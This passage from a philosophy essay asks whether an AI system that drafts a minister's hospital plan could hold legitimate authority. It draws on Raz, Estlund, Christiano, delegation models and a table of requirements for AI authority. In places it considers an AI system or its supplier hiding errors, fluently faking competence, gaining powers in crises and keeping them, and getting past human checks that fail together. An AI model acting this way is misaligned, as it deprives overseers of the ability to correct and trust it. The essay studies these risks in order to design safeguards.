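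The arrangement may also be unstable. If hospital managers got used to acting on the system's drafts before the minister signed them, the system would begin to coordinate the managers as she does now. It would still need some right to enforce its plans, but on Raz's theory one of the main differences between the system and the minister would be gone.

### Himma's objections

In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me…*, Himma (2007) argues that people can usually benefit from a better judge without letting that judge's directives replace their own reasons. They can give the advice great weight but remain free to act on their own view. He mentions cancer patients who check their doctors' advice against recent research. Checking is sensible because a doctor who treats many diseases can't keep up with the research on all of them, though patients should usually accept the advice even when they disagree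 with it.

Himma allows an exception when the gap in competence is large and the person knows it, because second-guessing is then likely to do harm. The minister seems to fall under this exception. Giving the system great weight, rather than deferring to it completely, helps only if her doubts are stronger when it is wrong than when it is right. If she can't tell a good plan from a bad one, her doubts are no evidence that the system is wrong, and she would do best to ignore them.

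In *Against Deference to Authority*, Quigley proposes a middle position. He recommends a habit of obeying the state automatically while staying ready to make exceptions, and argues that by Raz's own standard this leads to better outcomes than excluding one's own reasons. A minister with such a habit towards the system would normally sign its plans but would stop if one closed every hospital in the capital. The habit is a sensible precaution against gross errors, but it wouldn't help with a plan that was subtly worse than it should be, because nothing about the plan would make her stop.

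Himma also argues that good judgment alone cannot create a duty to obey. Suppose an adviser is never wrong about what morality requires and always tells people to do it. They ought to do everything she says, but only because they already had a duty to do it. Similarly, if the system always found the best hospital plan, the minister might have a duty to adopt it, but she would owe that duty to the patients. If the system recommended a worse plan one year, she would have no duty to adopt it, although hospital managers would still have to carry it out if she signed it.

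That is a strong reason not to give the system authority, but Himma's argument also counts against the minister's authority. Raz thinks that an authority can create new duties by solving coordination problems, for example by deciding which side of the road people drive on. Himma replies that driving on the wrong side is wrong because it endangers people who expect others to follow the rule, and that disobeying the authority doesn't make it any worse. If he is right, managers should follow the hospital plan mainly because other hospitals are relying on it, and the minister's signature would matter only because it led them to do so.

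Himma's best-known example compares two imaginary countries. In Coercia, officials always enact what reason requires, but they despise their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them, and the subjects would overthrow them if they could. Consentia has elected officials who judge no better than ordinary citizens, but they consult people and voters can remove them. If the normal justification thesis were sufficient for legitimacy, Coercia would be legitimate, and the thesis would give no reason to think that Consentia was. Himma thinks that Consentia is plainly the legitimate one.

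This example is persuasive largely because the officials are racist. An AI system could be as accurate as they are without despising anyone, and Coercia would look better if its officials were polite and unprejudiced, but its people would still have no way to be heard. Himma also objects that Raz's theory would allow a perfect government to regulate people's sex lives. Raz's independence condition answers this objection well, but it helps less with Coercia, where people are excluded from public decisions rather than private ones.

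### Whether people can know who is competent

So far we have assumed that the system plans better than the minister, but someone has to establish that. In *The Problem of Authority*, his 2006 revision of the theory, Raz argues that people can have authority only if those subject to it can know that they meet the conditions for it. Otherwise, obeying the right authority would be a matter of luck. People should investigate more thoroughly when more is at stake. But if no reasonable amount of investigation would show that someone is a better guide, that person has no authority, even if they are one. By this standard, even a brilliant system has no authority over anyone if nobody can tell how good it is.

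Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, asks whether people must believe that an authority meets Raz's conditions, and finds support for both answers in Raz's work. If they must, obeying is still a way of using their own judgment, as Raz wanted. But people with stubborn false beliefs would then escape the state's authority, whereas Raz thought Nazis and religious extremists were among the people we most need a government to control. Raz sometimes suggests it is enough if people of normal capacities could in principle come to see the justification, partly by relying on what others tell them. Kirby doesn't see what "in principle" means for someone who has thought hard about a question and still reached the wrong answer.

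The hospital plan raises a problem on either reading of Raz's condition. Patients can't assess the system themselves, but they could take the word of auditors, just as they take a pharmacist's word about a pill. The auditors would then need some way of knowing whether the system plans better than the minister. If nobody can find that out, the system fails even the more lenient reading.

Placani doubts that people can satisfy the condition even for ordinary authorities. She argues that the normal justification thesis gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not a reason to believe that it is. Scientists do something similar when they work with a theory they don't think is true. This is her weakest objection, because if Raz is right that being a better guide is most of what makes an authority legitimate, evidence that someone is a better guide is also evidence that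 they are legitimate.

Her second objection is that people may be unable to compare the value of deciding well with the value of deciding for themselves. Raz admits that this happens, and that there may then be no answer to whether someone is under an authority. Whether a country should decide for itself how to trade off maternity care against stroke care could easily be such a case.

Placani's most serious objection is that Raz never fully explains "right reason", which authorities are supposed to help people follow, and that people who disagree about values will disagree about whether an authority has helped. This rarely matters with pills, since nearly everyone agrees that poisoning patients is bad. But people with different values might disagree about whether a hospital plan is a success if it saves lives in one region and lengthens journeys in another. Placani adds that people who set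 their own reasons aside may never learn whether a directive was right. If the minister always signs the system's plan, for example, nobody will find out how the alternatives would have worked.

### Whether a track record is enough

A natural reply to Placani is that we often identify good judges by their results. We can learn that one weather forecaster is better than another without a theory of right reason. But a hospital plan comes only once a year. Even if auditors could tell each year whether the system had picked the better of two plans, they would need about 150 plans to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a system that is right 60% of the time from a coin toss, at the usual 5% significance level. They could detect a bigger advantage with fewer plans, but five good years are weak evidence if nobody knows how the hospitals would have done under another plan.

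Auditors can grade smaller predictions much faster. The system may make thousands of forecasts a year about how many beds a hospital will need or how long ambulances will take. If it consistently beats the ministry's own analysts, the minister has good reason to believe its forecasts even if she doesn't understand how it makes them. A track record can satisfy Raz's condition on such questions.

A system's track record covers only the decisions people can grade, which leaves out the hardest ones. If auditors can grade 90 of every 100 recommendations and find about 95% of those correct, the system could be right about all of the other ten or none of them, and the record would look the same. There is also some reason to expect it to do worse on those ten, since they are harder and its developers can correct only the mistakes that somebody notices. The minister most needs the system's help with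 these decisions. We let surgeons with good records on routine operations attempt difficult ones, but other surgeons can judge the results. Researchers are working on ways to grade AI work that exceeds human ability, but without such methods the competence view offers little guidance on the hardest cases.

If nobody can tell whether the system or the minister is better at the hardest parts of the plan, superior judgment gives neither of them authority over those parts. The hospitals still need a plan, and they will almost certainly do better with a shared one than if 120 managers each write their own. Raz can therefore say that managers ought to follow the minister because she can coordinate them, which they can easily know. But the same is true of anyone else the managers would follow, so it doesn't explain why the right to decide belongs to her.

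## The view that authority comes from authorisation, not knowledge

On the authorisation view, the minister has the right to decide because voters elected a parliament, the parliament supports the government that appointed her, and a statute lets her sign the plan. The AI system has no such mandate. Gholinejad applies the same reasoning to software in *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), arguing that an AI agent may predict a decision's consequences better than any engineer and still not be entitled to make it, because a project's owners answer for its costs and risks. Supporters of the view still have to explain why a mandate should count for more than better judgment.

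### The expert/boss fallacy

Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer authority from knowledge. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he challenges anyone who does this by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to treat people comes mainly from their consent rather than from medical knowledge. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and he thinks expertise alone can't provide it. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he says that the argument for rule by experts lacks a premise connecting expertise to authority.

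Estlund thinks expertise could be a basis for authority only if the claim to expertise were acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. A point of view can qualify without being true. Suppose one religion is true, so its clergy know best how people should live. Members of other faiths mistakenly doubt that the clergy are experts, but Estlund thinks their doubts are still enough to block the clergy's claim to rule them. Some points of view don't qualify, such as that of a racist who rejects political equality because he thinks his own race should rule.

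The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that the acceptability requirement comes close to assuming that democracy is right. His first point is an objection to bare majority rule, which Estlund doesn't defend. The second is harder to answer. Viehoff notes in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) that critics doubt there is a principled way to decide which points of view qualify. That doubt matters less for the hospital plan, because people whom nobody would want to disqualify disagree about maternity wards and stroke care.

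Estlund does care about the quality of decisions. Making laws by coin toss would be perfectly fair, since everyone would have the same chance of affecting the outcome, but nobody would accept it. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer has a duty not to free a convicted prisoner even if the jury made a mistake, but it is hard to see why he would have that duty if trials convicted people at random. In the same way, an unjust law can bind people if the procedure that produced it does better than chance and is the most accurate one that all qualified points of view can accept, even if more accurate procedures exist.

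So the minister doesn't lose her authority just because the AI system judges better than she does. It is more of a problem that she judges no better than a coin toss. Estlund's test applies to the whole procedure, including elections, parliamentary debate and the AI system, so the procedure could still do much better than chance. But much of the procedure's accuracy would then come from the system, and the public has to be able to recognise that accuracy. Citizens could recognise it far more easily in the system's forecasts than in its trade-offs between maternity wards and stroke care.

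### Recognising the expert

Viehoff reaches a similar conclusion without relying on political equality or qualified points of view. He grants that some people know more about politics than others. Like Raz, he thinks the best reason to obey them is that doing so makes up for one's own unreliability. Raz already required that people be able to identify the better guide. Viehoff adds that they must be better at identifying the expert than at answering the original question themselves.

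The worse the impostors are, the more reliably a voter must identify real experts to gain by deferring. Suppose a voter answers 60 out of 100 policy questions correctly, a real expert answers 80, and an impostor answers 40. If she defers to one of the two, she gains only if she picks the expert more than half the time. If the impostor were always wrong, she would have to pick the expert more than three-quarters of the time.

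A government also needs authority over most of the country, so most people must have reason to obey the same expert. Viehoff thinks this is unlikely. People who can't make shoes can still agree on who is a good shoemaker, because they can all tell whether their shoes fit. But they can judge someone's record on moral questions only by their own moral views, which differ. A voter who cares most about rural areas and one who wants to save as many lives as possible will probably pick different experts. They may agree on who is unbiased, but many people are unbiased, so this doesn't tell them whom to obey.

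People can benefit from obeying an expert without knowing that the person is an expert, as young children do when they obey their parents. A society could have a custom of obeying whoever has some visible feature that happens to go with good judgment. Viehoff expects such a custom to go wrong, because ambitious people would acquire the feature without the judgment, and nobody would have both the power and the incentive to change the custom. In AI systems, fluent answers could easily become that kind of feature. A company can train a system to sound wise about hospital budgets far more easily than it can find out whether the system's judgment is good.

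Viehoff acknowledges that his argument rests on facts about present-day societies. If most people came to trust the same AI system, they would no longer be divided over whom to follow, but they would still need to be right to trust it. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Fabienne Peter instead rejects rule by experts because political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. Better AI could weaken her objection considerably but leave Viehoff's intact.

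Experts can more easily have authority over how to achieve a goal. In Viehoff's example, someone has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who can't perform the resuscitation himself tells another passenger what to do. The passenger should obey because he already has a duty to help and the doctor knows how. Similarly, once the minister has decided to cut stroke deaths in the north, she may have good reason to do exactly what the system recommends. But a government also has to decide how much that goal is worth, and knowing how to achieve it doesn't settle that.

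Viehoff also distinguishes obeying someone because they are an expert from appointing an expert to an office. Suppose a country's rules assign an office to the wisest candidate, and the second wisest gets it by mistake. She, not the wisest candidate, has the authority of the office. Voters can therefore prefer competent ministers even though a minister's authority doesn't come from her competence.

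This leaves open whether a country could give the office to the AI system. Viehoff suggests that if equality in decision-making is part of what gives an office its authority, then protecting that equality should generally take priority over making more accurate decisions. He doesn't defend this at length, but Thomas Christiano has a theory of why equality matters so much.

### An equal say

Christiano summarises his theory in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011). People who live under the same laws disagree about justice, and they have a strong interest in having their judgment respected. He argues that a society must therefore treat them as equals in a way they can all see. Following the correct theory of justice isn't enough, because people disagree about which theory is correct, but everyone can see that they have an equal say in making the laws. He thinks an equal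 say is especially appropriate where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops, as he believes they do in many modern states.

On this theory, someone who can't read a budget has as much claim to a vote as an economist. Rule by an AI system would ignore everyone's judgment, which Christiano wants a society to respect. One could object that it would still treat people equally, since none of them would have a say, but whoever chose the system's goals would have far more influence than anyone else.

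*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses who should choose such goals. Because reasonable people disagree about values, nobody can justify a system's goals simply by showing that they are correct. Giving everyone affected a say might justify the goals politically, but Steingrüber and Baum also find serious problems with this solution and suggest combining expert judgment with public participation. They think that certainty about the right values could justify imposing those values. Estlund would disagree, since he thinks some people could reasonably reject even a true doctrine as a basis for ruling them.

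Christiano thinks that even a democratic decision has no authority if it clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights, for example by barring a single innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. Closing a maternity ward isn't a violation of this kind. A plan that quietly gave one ethnic group worse care would be a harder case, because the minister and the public might have no way to detect the violation.

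### Voting for an unread bill

All of these theories assume that the minister, or the parliament behind her, actually made a decision. The same doubt arises when legislators vote for bills they haven't read. Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, 357 representatives and 98 senators in the US Congress voted for the Patriot Act. *I Voted for What?* (2019) expresses doubt that each of them carefully read it and the statutes it amended. In Ontario, a bill has to pass three votes, but legislators occasionally introduce and pass a bill within minutes.

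Raz argues in *Intention in Interpretation* that giving someone the power to make law makes sense only if they have some control over what law they make. But he requires legislators to intend only that the text in front of them become law, with whatever meaning their country's legal conventions give it, so they don't need to know what it says.

Requiring this minimal intention rules out some mistakes. A legislator who presses the wrong button doesn't count as voting for the bill, and the minister wouldn't count as approving a plan that an aide slipped into the wrong folder. The requirement also means that nothing becomes law unless people choose to enact it, and it leaves everyone with a definite text that they can read, criticise and repeal. A similar idea applies outside legislatures, since courts often hold people to contracts they signed unread. The minister easily meets this standard.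 It would be less clear that she met it if she had set her computer to sign whatever the system sent, because she would then have no intention about this particular plan.

Legislators can have the minimal intention without any of them wanting what the text does. In *Legislators' Intentions and Unintentional Legislation* (1995), Waldron goes further than Raz by arguing that a statute can have authority even if it matches no legislator's intention, which may happen when many people with different aims vote on a series of amendments. Others find this hard to accept. *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* compares unintended statutes to the pattern of bones in a shaman's ritual, and adds that the shaman can at least interpret the bones. According to *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation*, telling people that a majority happened to win the vote does little to justify coercing them,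 and they need to hear what public purpose the law serves.

Legislators can share such a purpose without reading the bill. In *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, Tan imagines a marketing committee in which a few members write a slogan and plan how to use it. If the full committee then votes for the slogan, it seems natural to attribute those members' plan to the whole committee. Parliaments can work similarly. After an Australian court found that part of the Migration Act didn't set out all the fair-hearing rules for visa applicants, the minister proposed an amendment and told parliament that the Act's own rules would now cover every application. Members who voted for the amendment could adopt that purpose by deferring to the minister.

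The AI-written plan makes this harder. The health minister can adopt its general aims, such as reducing stroke deaths within the budget, but perhaps nobody had a purpose in closing one ward rather than another. The same can happen without AI. A council that allocates flats by a points formula doesn't intend any particular family to wait another year. The council may still be able to justify the wait to the family if the formula actually serves its stated purposes. Likewise, the minister could tell a patient that the closure serves aims parliament approved, but the minister herself can't judge whether that is true.

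### Consenting to surgery

Patients regularly authorise operations they can't evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that Plato argued against democracy by pointing out that sick people go to a doctor rather than hold a vote. Yet in modern medicine, a patient with no medical training can veto the advice of any number of experts. If her consent to heart surgery is valid, it seems the minister's approval could be valid too.

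In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill thinks consent procedures are valuable mainly because they give patients reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. She disagrees with the many writers on medical ethics who say that consent matters because it respects patients' autonomy, since consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as independent ones. To have this assurance, patients need a manageable amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and, where possible, an easy way to change their minds, but they don't need to understand every detail.

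*Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts her criticism of other accounts but finds her own inadequate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that her account has trouble with. Suppose a doctor explains a surgery honestly and clearly, then discovers that the patient has misunderstood a serious risk. The doctor should try to explain the risk again, even though nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. Understanding therefore seems to matter to some extent for its own sake, even if a patient can consent without being able to evaluate the surgery.

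The minister wasn't coerced into signing the plan, but she had less freedom to refuse than it seemed if rejecting it would have left 120 hospitals without a budget on the first day of the financial year. Nobody lied to her, though O'Neill thinks people should also be able to judge that they aren't being deceived. A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another surgeon, who can usually assess the advice, but the minister has nobody comparable to ask.

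The AI system provides more information on request than most surgeons would. But O'Neill's safeguard works only if that information is accurate, and the minister can't check the system's answers any more easily than she can check its plan. If the system overestimated how many patients would use the new stroke units, its answers to her further questions might be based on the same mistake.

The minister can withdraw some of her approval later. O'Neill points out that a patient can stop chemotherapy but can't have her appendix put back. Similarly, the minister can move money back to a region next year, but she may not be able to reopen a maternity ward once its midwives have found other jobs.

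O'Neill also argues that people consent to something only under some description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to everything the description implies. At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, some parents agreed to the removal of tissue and later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but she thinks the parents were right. By the same logic, a minister who read in the summary that the plan would "modernise maternity care" didn't thereby consent to closing a particular ward. Raz's minimal intention, however, covers the whole text whether or not the minister read it, so the plan can bind the hospitals even if she never consented, in O'Neill's sense, to much of what it does.

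The analogy also fails because the patient authorises something done to her own body, whereas the minister authorises something done to other people. O'Neill herself says that informed consent is useless for choosing public health policies, since a government can't adjust the purity of tap water to suit each person. Surgery shows that people can validly authorise what they can't evaluate, but not that they may do so on behalf of others. The minister needs an argument like Estlund's or Christiano's to justify that. She should probably also be more careful than a patient, because people may take risks with their own health that nobody else may take for them.

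### When authorisation stops making a difference

Suppose that every party in the country uses the same AI system, and that every health minister signs whatever health plan it writes. The signatures are all valid, but voters can only replace the minister, not change the plans, so they have an equal say in a choice that makes no difference. Lazar's complaint about uninformed authorisation wouldn't cover this case, because the voters might know what was happening. Authorisation is valuable largely because it lets people govern themselves, and it doesn't do that if nothing about a plan could lead anyone to reject it.

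A supporter of the authorisation view can reply that self-government has never required people to evaluate every decision. A patient who chooses to risk an operation rather than live with the pain is running her own life, even though she can't judge the surgeon's technique. The minister may be unable to tell which of two plans is better overall, but she can see whether a plan closes a ward she promised to keep open and decide how much priority to give rural areas. If voters elect a party that cares more about maternity care and get a different plan as a result, they still have some control over the hospitals.

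This is a good reply as long as these choices change the plan in the way people intended. If the minister asks for shorter drives to maternity wards, anyone with a map can check whether the new plan shortens them. But if she asks for fewer stroke deaths, the system may produce a very different plan that doesn't reduce them, and she may not find out for years.

People might also hand over more of the choice than they realise. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), Revel and Pénigaud examine software that collects people's opinions and summarises what a group thinks. They argue that "what the people want" has no definite answer apart from the methods used to find it, so the summaries should be used to help people deliberate, not to make binding decisions for them. They worry that people will rely on the software too much and mistake its output for their own collective judgement.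 They mention Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer decides who will run the country for the next year after briefly interviewing a single voter.

People could lose what is left of their control if they believe that a system is superintelligent, whether or not it is. People normally authorise officials on certain conditions, and can take the power back if an official breaks them. But this protects people only if they are willing to conclude that someone has broken the conditions. If the minister and the voters believe that the system is far wiser than they are, then whenever a plan looks wrong to them, they will assume that they have misunderstood it. The law may still allow them to stop using the system, but no plan the system proposed could persuade them to, so a conditional authorisation will have become unconditional in practice.

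They could guard against this by choosing conditions that they can check without outthinking the system. Parliament could require that nobody live more than an hour from a maternity ward, or that the system's role end after four years unless members vote to renew it. Such rules would sometimes exclude a better plan, but they would no longer protect anyone if parliament made an exception whenever the system recommended one.

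## The view that authority survives through delegation

Politicians have always had to rely on people who know more than they do. Max Weber, the early twentieth-century German sociologist of bureaucracy, thought that a minister facing trained civil servants was an amateur facing experts, as were parliaments, kings and voters in a referendum. Civil servants made matters worse by keeping their knowledge secret, even when this served only their own power. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees against serfdom, his officials ignored them as an amateur's whims.

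Some rulers controlled their expert officials better than others did, without becoming experts themselves. Weber observed that a constitutional king could control his officials better than an absolute monarch could, because other people criticised the officials in public, whereas an absolute monarch knew only what his officials told him. Rulers also formed councils of experts so that each would keep the others in check.

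The delegation view generalises these tactics. The health minister needn't judge the AI-written hospital plan herself if she can choose, monitor and replace whoever judges it for her.

### Learning from people who might lie

In *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argue that complexity has not left most legislators powerless. They call someone who delegates a task the principal, and write that "the principal need not become an expert herself". They imagine a legislature that must either accept an expert's proposal or keep the existing policy. Delegating to the expert can't leave the legislature worse off if it knows enough to tell which of the two is better for it, or if the proposal that suits the expert best also suits the legislature best.

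The minister can't tell whether the hospital plan is better than last year's, and she doesn't know whether the system is pursuing exactly what she wants. She could study hospital funding for several years, question the system, or ask somebody else who understands the plan. Asking is quicker, but whoever she asks might deceive her. Lupia and McCubbins describe four conditions that help a listener learn despite that risk.

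A legislature can learn something from an official's proposal if making it costs him money. If he has to spend $100 to propose a new policy, it must be worth at least $100 more to him than the old one, which gives the legislature some idea of how big a change he wants. A penalty for lying can also make an adviser's recommendation more informative. Suppose an adviser gains $11 if the legislature rejects a proposal, $19 if it accepts proposal X and $24 if it accepts proposal Y, and lying costs him $10. If X is bad for the legislature, he won't lie to get it through, because he would gain only $8 more than if it were rejected. He might lie for Y, which would gain him $13 more. A legislature that hears him recommend a proposal can therefore rule out a harmful X but not a harmful Y. It also helps if the adviser wants the same results as the legislature, or if somebody is likely to check what he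 says.

Legislatures can create some of these conditions themselves. Lupia and McCubbins conclude that the structure of the US Congress gives ordinary members considerable control over the experts they rely on, but that most legislators in Britain and Japan have relatively little.

The conditions help less with the hospital system. It can draft another plan with almost no effort, so the fact that it drafted one isn't evidence of how much is at stake. The supplier would pay any fine for false statements, so it would have a reason to prevent those that somebody might detect. It can train the system to pursue the ministry's aims, but the minister would need some way to find out whether the training worked. A lot therefore depends on whether technical methods of checking work on plans that nobody can follow. In the model, the expert also knows exactly what a proposal will do. A penalty for lying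 won't correct a system that mistakenly overestimates how many patients will use a stroke unit.

Lupia (2004) summarizes a later version of the model, in which a speaker who faces no penalties or checks can persuade people only if they believe, perhaps wrongly, that he knows the subject and shares their interests.

### Choosing between experts

The minister could ask independent experts whether to trust the system, but she would have to choose them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably decide between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, how those who assess experts rate them (including the bodies that award qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

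A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. She may still notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other answers none, and Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show that someone is a practised debater. An AI system's fluent answers may likewise only show that it is skilled at debate.

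Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. The minister can therefore discount a glowing report on the system if the system's supplier paid for it. She will have more trouble spotting a bias that a whole profession shares.

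Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they don't think independently. Suppose good and bad plans are equally common, and an auditor approves 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. When the auditor approves a plan, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 67%. If a second auditor with the same record works independently and also approves it, the chance rises to 80%. But if the second auditor approves whatever the first one approves, it stays at 67%. Goldman shows that even a second auditor who doesn't always follow the first adds nothing if he is as likely to go along with the first auditor's mistakes as with the correct judgments. The same problem may arise if the minister asks several AI models to review the plan, because models trained on much the same data may make the same mistakes.

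Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone can later answer some questions that only experts can answer today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether there is one. People can check the plan's forecasts of ambulance times in the same way, but not its choice between maternity wards and stroke care. Suppliers also replace their models often, and the old model's record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

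Using Goldman's evidence well takes some expertise too. The minister has to know something about how auditors work to tell whether two of them are independent, and something about the field to tell which qualifications matter. She can ask someone else, who can ask someone else in turn, but the chain has to end with a person who can evaluate the plan or with results that anyone can see.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people find it harder to notice failures in an AI system than in a human expert, because the system doesn't hesitate, doubt itself or reason in ways they can follow. This claim is too strong for current language models, which often express doubt and explain their reasoning, although the minister can't easily tell whether that reasoning produced the plan. Lange would let people defer to a system with a clear advantage over them unless the question lies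 outside the area in which people have tested the system, the system shows signs of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something relevant that the system probably didn't consider.

The minister can apply this without evaluating the plan. If she knows that engineers are about to close the only bridge between a town and its nearest remaining maternity ward, and the plan doesn't mention the bridge, she has a good reason to send it back. This is evidence that the plan is wrong, unlike a general feeling of unease. But she won't catch a flaw that triggers none of the four exceptions.

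### What the right to overrule is worth

A minister who depends on a better-informed agent could keep the right to overrule it or give that right away. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the source of economists' distinction between formal and real authority, provides a way to calculate how much difference this choice makes.

In their model, an agent looks for a project on the principal's behalf. With probability E, the principal learns what every project would yield, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent learns this with probability e. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, so α measures how closely their interests match. Some projects are so bad that neither would choose a project without knowing what it would yield.

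Unless the principal and the agent are both informed, her payoff is the same whether or not she keeps the right to decide. If only she is informed, she gets B even when the agent decides, because an agent who knows nothing will take her suggestion. If only the agent is informed, she gets αB even when she decides, because approving the option he prefers is better for her than doing nothing or guessing. If neither is informed, they do nothing and she gets nothing.

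The right matters only if both are informed, which happens with probability E × e. She then gets B if she decides and αB if the agent does. So, as long as E and e stay fixed, keeping formal authority is worth

E × e × (1 − α) × B.

Aghion and Tirole's equations give the same result. Before subtracting the cost of gathering information, the principal expects EB + (1 − E)eαB if she keeps the right to decide and eαB + (1 − e)EB if she gives it away. The difference between the two is the formula above.

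Suppose the best hospital plan is worth 100 to the minister, the AI system always knows what every plan would do (e = 1), and the plan it prefers is worth 90 to her on average (α = 0.9). If she can evaluate the plans 30% of the time, her expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 90 = 93 if she keeps the right to overrule the system and 90 if she gives up that right, so the right is worth 3. If she can never evaluate the plans, her expected value is 90 either way, and the right is worth nothing.

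The more the system's aims differ from the minister's, the more valuable the right is to her, but only if she can use it. If the plan the system favours were worth only 50 to her, the right would be worth 15 if she could evaluate the plans 30% of the time. It would be worth nothing if she never could, even though she would have much more reason to want it.

This result depends on the assumption that the agent's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole mention an exception in a footnote. Suppose one of the projects the agent might recommend would harm the principal, and the agent can prove that his proposal isn't that one. The principal can then refuse to sign until he proves it, even if she knows nothing else about the projects. Similarly, the minister could refuse any plan unless the system's supplier proved that it kept an emergency department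 open in every region. Her signature would again serve a purpose, but only as protection against harms she had thought of in advance.

The calculation also holds effort fixed, whereas most of the paper is about how effort changes. When the minister can fall back on a plan worth 90, finding out which plan is best gains her only 10, compared with 100 without the system. The better the system is, the less reason she has to do the work that would let her overrule it, so E may gradually fall towards zero even though nobody has taken any power from her. A civil servant who expects the minister to overrule him will also put less effort into finding good projects, so she may do better by giving him the right to decide. This is a weaker reason to give that right to software, since its effort presumably doesn't depend on who decides.

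The model also helps explain the secrecy Weber complained about. An agent gets his favourite project only while the principal is uninformed, so if their interests differ enough, he does better by withholding information that would help her investigate. The hospital system may have no such motive, but a supplier hoping to renew its contract might.

Aghion and Tirole's basic model covers a single decision, so it leaves out the right to dismiss the agent. They come closer to it in an extension where the agent acts without asking and the principal can stop him later at some harm to herself, as a legislature can impeach a president. She stops him only if she finds out that his decision would hurt her more than stopping him would. A right like this could be valuable to a minister who never understands a plan in advance, as long as bad results eventually show and the hospitals could manage without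 the system.

Finally, the model includes only what the chosen project is worth to the principal. It assigns no value to her being the one who decides, or to voters being able to replace her. Christiano thinks that justice requires an equal say in making the laws, so for him those are the main reasons for her to have the right to overrule the system. If that right has a value of zero in the model, using it won't improve the plan, but she may still be the only one entitled to approve the plan.

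### Independent agencies as a precedent

Democracies already let unelected experts make binding decisions. Central banks set interest rates, for example, partly because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. Rost uses bodies like these to work out what requirements an AI system with binding powers would have to meet. The hypothetical system is far more capable than any human institution, but it has a limited mandate, and people can in principle override it. Rost sets six requirements, tests each on a different existing case, and then applies all six to the system.

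| Requirement | Existing case | How it fares | The hypothetical AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can follow the justification for its power | COMPAS, software that a Wisconsin court let judges use in sentencing | Partly fails: its maker kept the method secret, so the court required warnings about it | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability: it explains itself and faces consequences | Central banks | Largely passes | Falls short, but better technology might help |
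| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators and modern emergency powers | Cincinnatus resigned within weeks, but modern emergency powers tend to expand | Depends on unsolved technical problems |
| Non-domination: people can contest its power | The European Commission | Has many formal checks but faces too little political opposition | Fails, and needs new political theory |
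| Subsidiarity: it decides only what lower levels of government can't | National parliaments' "yellow card" against draft EU laws | Forces a review but not a withdrawal | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience: its failures don't bring down everything else | Financial regulation after 2008 | Has more safeguards than before, but reform was limited | Fails, but better institutions might help |

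Central banks do well on accountability because other people can judge their work. A bank publishes minutes, its governor answers questions from legislators whose staff include economists, and the government can appoint someone else when the governor's term ends. Anyone can look up the inflation rate. If a bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and the government can still choose a new one. Rost doesn't test central banks against the other five requirements, so this success doesn't prove that they would meet the rest.

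The four outright failures have different causes. The AI authority fails on legitimacy because citizens couldn't follow its reasons even if they had full access to them. It fails on non-domination because its power to interfere with people comes from being so much more capable than they are, and no reform of its mandate would change that. It fails on subsidiarity because it could nearly always show that it would do better than a lower level of government. Legislators might hand it one task after another, each for a good reason. It might also gain powers in a crisis and keep them, or expand into new areas because problems in one area affect another. It fails on resilience because it is a single point of failure, which several systems checking each other might avoid.

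Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all require people to evaluate what the authority does, and Rost expects these safeguards to fail together. Suppose courts, legislators and journalists each miss 20% of bad decisions. If their mistakes are independent, 1 bad decision in 125 will get past all three, but if they all miss the same ones, 1 in 5 will. If none of them can evaluate the decisions at all, adding a fourth group of reviewers in the same position won't help.

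One could object that Rost reaches this result by taking requirements from theories that assume people can understand their rulers, and applying them to a ruler nobody can understand. Rost replies that the requirements aren't rigged, since existing institutions get mixed results, which fairly answers the charge that nothing could pass. But Rost also rules out a proposal for failing any one requirement, while admitting that existing institutions don't fully meet all six. So the useful comparison is how badly proposals and existing institutions fail, and whether anyone could fix those failures.

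Unlike this hypothetical authority, the minister's system has no binding powers, and analysts can check many of its forecasts. Rost also distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet inspect from reasoning that no human could follow, and accepts that better tools might solve the legitimacy problem in the first case. The central bank is therefore a good precedent only for the parts of the plan that outsiders can judge, such as its bed forecasts.

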